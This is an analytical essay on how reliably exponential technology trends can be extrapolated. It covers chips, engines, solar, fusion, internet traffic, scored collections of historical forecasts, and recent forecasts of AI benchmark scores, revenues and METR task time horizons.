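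Trends in energy, speed and size may meet physical limits sooner than trends in information. An aeroplane has to carry passengers who don't get lighter, and a solar panel cannot deliver more energy than the sunlight that falls on it. A unit of information has no fixed size, so engineers can keep storing it in smaller parts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* compares silicon chips with silicon solar panels. Over about fifty years, the computing power of a chip of a given size rose more than a billionfold, while the output of a solar panel of a given size roughly doubled.

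Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, explain such differences by how performance changes with size. With Dennard scaling, smaller parts give a chip both a faster clock and more transistors. If the parts shrink to a fraction s of their former length, the two effects together raise computing performance as 1/s³, so halving the parts gives an eightfold gain. A combustion engine gains from being larger, because it loses less of its heat through its surface, but its power per unit of volume follows

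A − B/s

where s is now the size of the engine and A and B are constants. However large the engine becomes, this never exceeds A.

Their model combines this with a second factor, the number of other parts that each change disturbs:

improvement rate = K × a/d

All technologies share one stock of usable ideas, which grows at rate K. The exponent a is about 3 for chips and 1 or less for engines. The number of parts that a typical change affects, including the changed part, is d. If a change to one component upsets five others, many ideas that would improve that component make the whole machine worse, and engineers have to drop them.

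Estimated improvement rates fit this pattern. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies, with the method calibrated on 30 technologies whose performance had been measured. The estimates were 42.6% a year for semiconductors and 14.0% for combustion engines, and nearly all of the twenty fastest-improving technologies involved software. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* puts most gains in energy, materials and transport at 1.5 to 3% a year.

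These figures show how fast technologies improve, not how long they go on improving. If a and d stay constant, Basnet and Magee's equation gives the same growth rate forever. Clock rates fit this explanation worst, because they belonged to the fastest-improving part of the information industry and heat still stopped them from rising. A clock rate could be classed as a speed instead of a measure of information, but that choice is easy once the outcome is known. Solar power is less of an exception than it looks, since most of its growth came from making more panels.

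### Small units and large projects

Another possibility is that small, mass-produced products keep improving while large single projects stall. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on energy technologies of very different sizes. Technologies with cheaper units grew faster from 1% to 50% of their market, and technologies with smaller units had costs that fell more with each doubling of experience. Among 350 power projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants tended to have worse cost overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones.

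This explanation best accounts for the contrast between solar and nuclear power. It also fits ITER, whose start has slipped by 18 years, and Concorde, of which only 14 entered airline service. But the statistical relationships are loose. Unit cost accounted for only 22% of the variation in how quickly technologies spread, and unit size for 33% of the variation in learning rates. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly, because they needed roads and a different way of organising cities. Wilson and colleagues note that some large technologies, such as long-haul flights, have no small substitute.

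Clock rates are again the worst fit. Intel's engineers had plenty of practice, because the company made processors in enormous numbers and redesigned them every few years, but a transistor with a low threshold voltage leaks current no matter how experienced its designers are.

### Rising spending and staff

A smooth exponential trend can hide a steep rise in the effort behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip on the usual schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about 45 years earlier, in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore had to double roughly every eleven years to keep the growth rate constant. Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in other industries. If they are right, a trend may end when companies or governments stop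 increasing their spending, even if they don't cut it.

Fusion and solar power both fit the view that exponential trends depend on growing investment. Fusion's triple product stopped rising when the next machine required more money than any one country would pay. The solar trend continued because first subsidies and then sales paid for ever larger factories.

Some research points the other way. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which technologies kept improving exponentially although the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Basnet and Magee cite a study that found no link between how fast a technology improved and how many patents it attracted. The study's explanation was that science and invention help all technologies, and that each technology's design determines how much it benefits. These findings don't necessarily contradict Bloom and colleagues, because patents are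 a crude measure of effort, and comparing chips with engines cannot show what would happen to chips if half of all chip engineers left.

US electricity demand fits the pattern worst, because its growth slowed even though utilities kept spending heavily on power plants. Clock rates also stalled while chip research was still expanding.

Funding is both a cause and a result of growth, because a growing industry attracts money. A forecaster who explains a trend by its funding therefore has to predict budgets as well as technology. Budgets are sometimes easier to predict, since a research workforce that doubles every eleven years cannot keep growing faster than the population indefinitely.

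### Another route to the same service

Sometimes a measure stops improving, but people get what they wanted from it in another way. In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* forecast that personal computers would go from about 400 million instructions per second to 100 billion by 2012. Four-core desktop processors reached roughly that level on time, at clock rates below 4 GHz. The forecast succeeded because it predicted how much work a computer would do without specifying how designers would achieve it.

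However, the new route may be worse than the old one. Smil (2023) reports in *Tech Progress Is Slowing Down* that the performance of the best processors grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, by 23% from 2003 to 2011 and by less than 4% from 2015 to 2018. The doubling time therefore rose from 1.7 years to about 18. Smil also argues that transistor counts have fallen behind Moore's law. Doubling every two years from 1.9 billion in 2008 would have given about 60 billion in 2018, but a leading chip that year had 23.6 billion. The size of that shortfall depends on the starting point, because the 2008 chip was well ahead of the long-run trend. Doubling every two years from Intel's first microprocessor gives about 27 billion for 2018.

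Fusion power fits this explanation worst, because no other route has put fusion electricity on a grid. No failure could count against the explanation if its defenders could broaden the definition of the service after each one, for example by saying that people really wanted cheap electricity without coal, which solar panels now supply.

Aircraft speed raises the same difficulty. In *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*, Smil (2022) calculates that top travel speeds rose less than tenfold in the twentieth century, from 100 km/h on express trains to 900 km/h on jet airliners. Passengers later got cheaper seats instead of shorter flights. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* argues that people have expected better communications to take the place of faster travel for two centuries, and have been wrong each time because travel and communication grow together.

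### Whether a new driver will appear

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob and others argue that sceptics are often right that a particular driver of growth will run out, but wrong that the trend will end with it. Something the sceptics had not considered takes over. Their mistake is understandable, because it is easier to describe an obstacle than a way around it that nobody has found. On this view, a forecaster should give the trend some weight even when nobody can say what will sustain it.

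Progress has often continued through a switch to a new technology. Jets replaced propellers, and colliding beams gave physicists the energies that Platt doubted they could afford. *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (2018) reports that wired communication improved by about 14.3% a year, while wireless communication improved by 50.4% a year after the industry adopted digital chips. Singh and colleagues make a stronger claim, that S-curves describe single components, companies or short periods, while a whole technology improves exponentially in the long run. The evidence for this comes largely from technologies with long histories of measured improvement, so it may leave out the ones that stalled.

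The argument also provides no way to predict how long a new driver will take to arrive. Jets broke the propeller record within about a decade of the slowdown in the 1930s, but US oil production took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak. In fusion, even if SPARC achieves its design figure in 2027, a forecast based on the old trend will have been about 27 years too early.

The argument can be tested only if its defenders name the quantity and a deadline in advance. By that test, aircraft speed is clear evidence against it. At its pre-1965 pace, the speed record would have doubled almost five more times by late 2026. Defenders who reply that rockets took over, or that flying became cheaper, are changing the quantity after the result is known, since rockets don't carry passengers between cities and lower fares don't make planes faster.

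A working successor technology is better evidence that a trend will continue than the length of the trend so far. Engineers had run jet engines on test stands by 1937, two years before the last propeller record in the earlier list. When the SR-71 set its record in 1976, the scramjet was a possible successor, but its first hypersonic flight, a brief one, came 28 years later.

### Internet traffic and an outdated growth rate

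In all of these cases except internet traffic, forecasters began with a trend they had measured more or less correctly. In the late 1990s, many people extended a growth rate for internet traffic that was already wrong. The Department of Commerce report stated that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", or growing more than twelvefold a year, and credited a similar estimate to UUNET, one of the largest network operators.

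Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, checked the claim with Kerry Coffman. In Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, the estimates for the main US networks, in terabytes per month, are:

| December | Traffic | Average doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | – |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 12 months |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 3.7 months |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 11–13 months |

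Internet traffic doubled about every 110 days in 1995 and 1996, when the public first went online in large numbers. By 1997 it was doubling about once a year again, so the claim was already out of date when the government published it. Extending the claimed rate from the end of 1996 gives about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual figure. That is by far the largest error among the forecasts compared here, and it built up in only four years.

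In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the claim in the Commerce report back to a paper by the company Inktomi, and from there to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. As far as Odlyzko could tell, O'Dell had only ever spoken of UUNET's own capacity. Other people had repeated the claim as if it described traffic on all networks.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko worked through the common version of the claim, that traffic doubled every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second day and night, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000.

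Few people did the arithmetic on the claimed growth in network traffic. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, a company that sold network capacity, was still telling financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months and that the supply of optical fibre could not keep up. Coffman and Odlyzko think the telecommunications crash of 2000 happened because investors discovered that the industry had built, or was building, far more capacity than anyone was using.

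## What large collections of scored forecasts show

To count overshoots and undershoots fairly, researchers need to start with a list of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known and score every forecast on it. Those who have tried this report that between 3% and 100% of forecasts were correct, and much of that spread comes from how they chose and scored the forecasts.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

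In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently score each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

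*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts it covers were correct. About 80% were correct in computing and communications, but no more than half were in any of the other eight fields. The forecasts that the judging panel rated highest included business computers and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. It rated human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining lowest.

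Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply probabilities between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave every item on the main list a probability above 83%, so they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 forecasts to succeed.

The list names only things that the authors expected to appear, though, so a wrong item is nearly always something that failed to appear. Inventions that surprised the authors are not on the list, so they don't count as errors. A failure rate of 55% therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general expect too much.

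Albright asks whether Moore's law made computing easier to predict. It may have, because rapid growth makes up for a forecaster's mistakes. If an invention needs ten times the performance that the forecaster assumed, it comes less than seven years late in a field where performance doubles every two years, but 78 years late in one where it improves by 3% a year.

### How much depends on the scorer

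Military forecasters have a much better record. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, including uncrewed systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare, and found them quite accurate by several measures. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), puts the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined. One of the two researchers explains in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme often takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic research. Some of the technology of 2020 was therefore probably already in laboratories when the forecasters wrote.

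The software engineer Dan Luu found far lower accuracy among professional futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and kept those whose predictions were old enough to check. Several had made predictions too vague to score. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Luu also says that Alvin Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

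Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on the assumption that growth would continue and even accelerate in almost every field. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. By Luu's figures, it was rising by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

When predictions are vague, their accuracy score can depend more on the judge than on the forecaster. Kurzweil's admirers often say that 86% of his predictions were correct, but Luu checked the list behind that figure and found that 7% were.

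Luu's sample also favours bold claims, because cautious people rarely become famous futurists. For comparison, Luu added a few people remembered for good predictions and acknowledged that this could bias the results. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. Someone can win such bets without knowing when any particular trend will end.

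### Early and late forecasts

Fye and colleagues examined 300 technology forecasts in a project for the US Department of Defense. Forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it, a comparison that requires knowing when each event happened. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

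Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, repeated the exercise for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The sample came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including a RAND Corporation survey of experts, the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, and projections by NASA and the United Nations. The forecasts covered technology, population, economics, energy, natural resources and the environment. The researchers extracted 769 forecasts and could establish the outcome of 435. They dropped 12 of these for extreme date errors, which left 423.

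A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 36% of the forecasts succeeded. The table shows the five main methods. In the last column, "late" means events came later than forecast.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Had not come true by 2018 | Average timing of the rest |
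|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 33% | 0.6 years late |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 31% | 0.4 years early |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 41% | 1.4 years early |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 0.8 years early |
| Experts | 58 | 17% | 67% | 6.3 years early |

Trend forecasts did significantly better than expert forecasts, but the two groups came from different documents. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey. A single NASA report supplied half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts, and half of all the quantitative trend forecasts were UN population projections, which may be easier to get right than forecasts of inventions. The difference in the table may therefore reflect the choice of documents as much as the forecasting method.

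Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. The evidence doesn't support this for experts, who succeeded only 17% of the time. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and took the lack of a significant result as proof that the method was better.

Like Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that long-range forecasts were as likely to date an event too late as too early.

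### Forecasts of things that never happened

Mullins compared forecast dates with actual dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts, and on average those events happened about a year earlier than forecast. The other 187 forecasts, or 44%, had not come true when the researchers last checked. Mullins counted these as failures but had to leave them out of the comparison because they had no actual dates. Fye and colleagues' comparison of dates has the same limitation because it can include only events that happened.

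Many of the missing forecasts were too optimistic. In the 1970s NASA forecast that spacecraft in 2000 would have life-support systems that recycled everything, and that one kind of antenna would be 180 metres in diameter. Antennas of that kind in use in 2000 measured about 9 metres. The data also include a set of forecasts that Latin America's economy would grow by 5.4 to 7.3% a year from 1980 to 2000, but it grew by 2.3%. The forecasts of growth in income per person were also too high for Africa, Latin America, the Near East and the Far East.

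Including these forecasts could change the balance. If half of the 236 dated events came late and all 187 undated forecasts were overshoots, then 305 of the 423 forecasts, or 72%, predicted too much or too soon. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 187 were wrong in other ways. For example, NASA expected space missions in 2000 to need to transmit much less data than in 1974, but they transmitted far more. If the 187 were evenly split between overshoots and undershoots, the balance would stay even. Mullins does not report how they were split.

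Two-thirds of the expert forecasts had not come true. The events that did occur came more than six years earlier than forecast, on average, so the dates alone make the experts look misleadingly pessimistic.

The balance will also shift over time, as overdue forecasts come true and join the dated events as late ones. For example, NASA forecast that reusable heavy rockets able to land vertically would provide cheap transport to orbit by 2000. In 2018 the researchers found that such a rocket existed but had not yet been shown to be cheap.

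Some of the "early" events are doubtful too. The RAND experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a light, rocket-type weapon. The researchers dated the weapon's arrival to 1942, when the bazooka appeared, and so counted the forecast as 42 years too cautious. The experts presumably knew about the bazooka and meant something more advanced. Of the 12 forecasts that Mullins dropped as outliers, nine were for events that came early, and five of those events had supposedly happened before anyone made the forecast. Less extreme misreadings may remain in the data and make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

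### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study and found its results hard to learn from, for several reasons given in his review for Open Philanthropy. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the researchers found two sources with figures only for other years and had to estimate the number for 2000.

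Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%. Without probabilities, nobody can score the confident forecasts separately.

The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge. A forecaster can score well by predicting only what is nearly certain. A comparison with a simple rule, such as extending the past trend, would help, but researchers seldom have one. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used for comparison. Mullins's guess, for example, assumes that every event happens within a 59-year window, although many never happened.

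Finally, many forecasters had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasting avoid most of these problems, but the results he published in 2005 mostly cover forecasts of five years or less.

### Hindcasts of numerical trends

Hindcasts avoid several of these difficulties. A researcher applies a fixed rule to the data available at some past date and compares the result with later data, so the forecast is a precise number and doesn't depend on how much effort a forecaster made. Few published trend forecasts come with such a test. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 327 papers on extending technology trends. Only 25 met its criteria, which included checking the forecasts against held-back data.

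*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible starting year, the researchers fitted each rule to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law, which links cost to total production, did best, closely followed by the rule that costs fall exponentially at a steady rate. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of rule.

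Errors grew steadily with time. For the cost of electricity from home solar systems, Nagy and colleagues expected a forecast made from 2009 data to be off by a factor of about two by 2020 and about five by 2030. They ranked the forecasting rules by error size, so their results do not show how often the forecasts were too optimistic.

Farmer and Lafond did look at the direction of the errors. They treated the cost of each technology as a random walk with drift:

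yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so one that raises the cost in one year also raises it in all later years. In a model with a fixed trend line, the cost would tend to return to the line.

The forecaster does not know μ and estimates it from the average of the last m yearly changes. Call this estimate μ̂. For a forecast τ years ahead, the error is

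error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

If the shocks are independent and each has variance K², the sum of τ of them has variance τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies this to solar panels, for which Farmer and Lafond estimate K at 0.15. Each figure is the factor by which a forecast is off if its error is one standard deviation.

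| Years of past changes | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 33 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

More data improves long forecasts a lot but short ones only a little. Even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would typically be off by a factor of two after twenty years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Each hindcast used only the previous five yearly changes and covered up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. For the 20-year forecast from five years of data, this raises the factor from 4.5 to about eight. The tests included technologies whose trends changed abruptly, and they concluded that such breaks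 were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless.

Forecasts that extended exponential trends up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward predicting too much or too little progress. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. This longer-range result is less certain because it rests on fewer forecasts and fewer technologies, but it is still the most direct evidence on whether extending an exponential trend usually overestimates progress.

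### Technologies missing from the data

These databases over-represent technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production. Products that fail early rarely leave such a record. Fusion power has no sales to count, and Concorde's makers built only 20 aircraft. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that production rarely fell much for any technology in their data, and that total production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

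Another problem is that Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole period, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A real forecaster could not have known which technologies would pass that test. If a cost fell for ten years and then rose again, a forecaster might have extended the fall with confidence, but the technology could easily have been among the 13 that Farmer and Lafond excluded. Leaving out such cases makes trends look more reliable than they were.

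The sample is also dominated by chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Only four are computer hardware or electronic components. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end around that year, just before the oil shock of 1973–74 raised the cost of making many chemicals from oil.

Both studies also measure cost rather than performance. Cost can keep falling after speed or clock rate has hit a limit, as it did for airline seats and transistors. Farmer and Lafond would have recorded continued progress in transistor costs during years when forecasts of clock rates were failing badly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often performance trends stop.

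Some of the bias runs in the opposite direction. The hindcasts in cost databases never predict a slowdown, so these databases also leave out forecasters who doubted a trend that then continued.

### The share that overshot

None of these studies reports what share of confident exponential forecasts overshot. To calculate that share, researchers would need a collection of forecasts published at the time, with a growth rate and a level of confidence for each. They would also have to include forecasts of levels that were never reached.

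Mullins's 78 quantitative trend forecasts give a rough estimate of how often such forecasts overshoot. Of the 52 that came true, at least half did so later than predicted, with a median delay of 1.75 years. If the other 26 all overshot, at least two-thirds of the 78 predicted too much or too soon. But some of the 26 may not have overshot, and many of the late events were close enough to the predicted date to count as successes. Many of the forecasts also concerned populations rather than technologies, and not all assumed exponential growth.

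The hindcasts are more evenly balanced, at least for the first 11 years, but they may make human forecasters look better than they are. Farmer and Lafond made a forecast from every possible year, including years when progress had been slow. People are more likely to publish a bold forecast after a few years of unusually fast growth, and some of that growth is luck that won't last. For example, the people who extended the internet's growth rate from 1995 and 1996 had picked the two fastest years in the record.

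## How trend forecasts of AI have fared

People who forecast AI progress by extending trends in hardware and computing power often expected too much. Since 2022, however, forecasts of AI test scores and AI company revenues have mostly been too low.

### Forecasts from computing power

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations a second to match the human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer, which cost roughly $100 million, could already do about 1,000 trillion calculations a second, ten times as many per dollar as Moravec had forecast for 2010. But no computer of 2010 was anywhere near as capable as a person, so anyone who took the hardware dates as forecasts of human-level AI expected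 it too soon. Moravec himself expected robots as intelligent as people to be common later, by 2038.

Ray Kurzweil similarly forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that $1,000 would buy about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, which was right if graphics chips count. He also expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion a second, his estimate for the brain, by 2019. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 that year could do roughly 13 trillion, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,500, or about 200 if one counts the less precise arithmetic that AI programs often use. His best-known forecast, that a computer will pass as human in a demanding conversation test by 2029, is not yet due.

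In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. OpenAI did not forecast how long this would last, but warned against being confident that it would stop soon. Later measurements put the growth at four to five times a year, a doubling every five to six months. Over five years, the faster rate would lead to roughly 100 times as much computing power as the slower one.

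The faster rate could not last because it would have become too expensive. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, elevenfold annual growth in computing power requires spending to rise about eightfold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2018 would cost more than $300 billion in 2023. AI systems nevertheless improved quickly on the slower trend, so overestimating the growth in computing power did not lead to overestimating what AI could do.

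### Tournaments and surveys

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

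| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress overestimated climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high, so general caution doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors such an algorithm. The four AI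 questions are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models could explain all of them.

People who expected rapid progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

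| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

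Three of the starting figures rose soon afterwards when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, and some forecasters knew this. Forecasters overshot on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected scores to keep climbing steeply until they neared the maximum. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Its starting figure was several months out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

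In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

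Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd, unsure whether the faster pace would last, set many of the forecasts halfway between it and the older pace. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

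Forecasts missed by the most years in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

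*AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI development published in April 2025, underestimated revenue but overestimated the overall pace of events. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period. A forecaster who misjudged the speed-up of 2024 would also have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue, so the many undershoots are not all independent tests.

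### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these tests have a maximum score, so results must level off even if AI systems keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a measure without a maximum. It is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system fails half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs each AI system on each task six times, and a program usually judges whether the attempt succeeded. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

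p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the AI system succeeds at a task, t is the time a human needs for it, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 1, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

This logistic curve describes how one system's success depends on the length of the task. It does not show how the horizon will change as companies release new systems.

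A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, which an AI system usually finishes much faster. The system's success rate varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a newcomer, so someone who already knows a company's software would often be much quicker.

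### From fifty minutes to sixteen hours

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The table compares the horizons of later record-holders with two projections from that figure, one doubling every seven months and the other every four.

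| Model | METR published | Measured horizon (hours) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

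METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. But a forecast that extended the seven-month doubling trend would have been too low by a factor of almost five after only 14 months.

Some people expected even more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls fairly good arguments that the horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing one kind of training. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

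A few months later, forecasts were too low again. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. Five weeks later METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the January forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative, but notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

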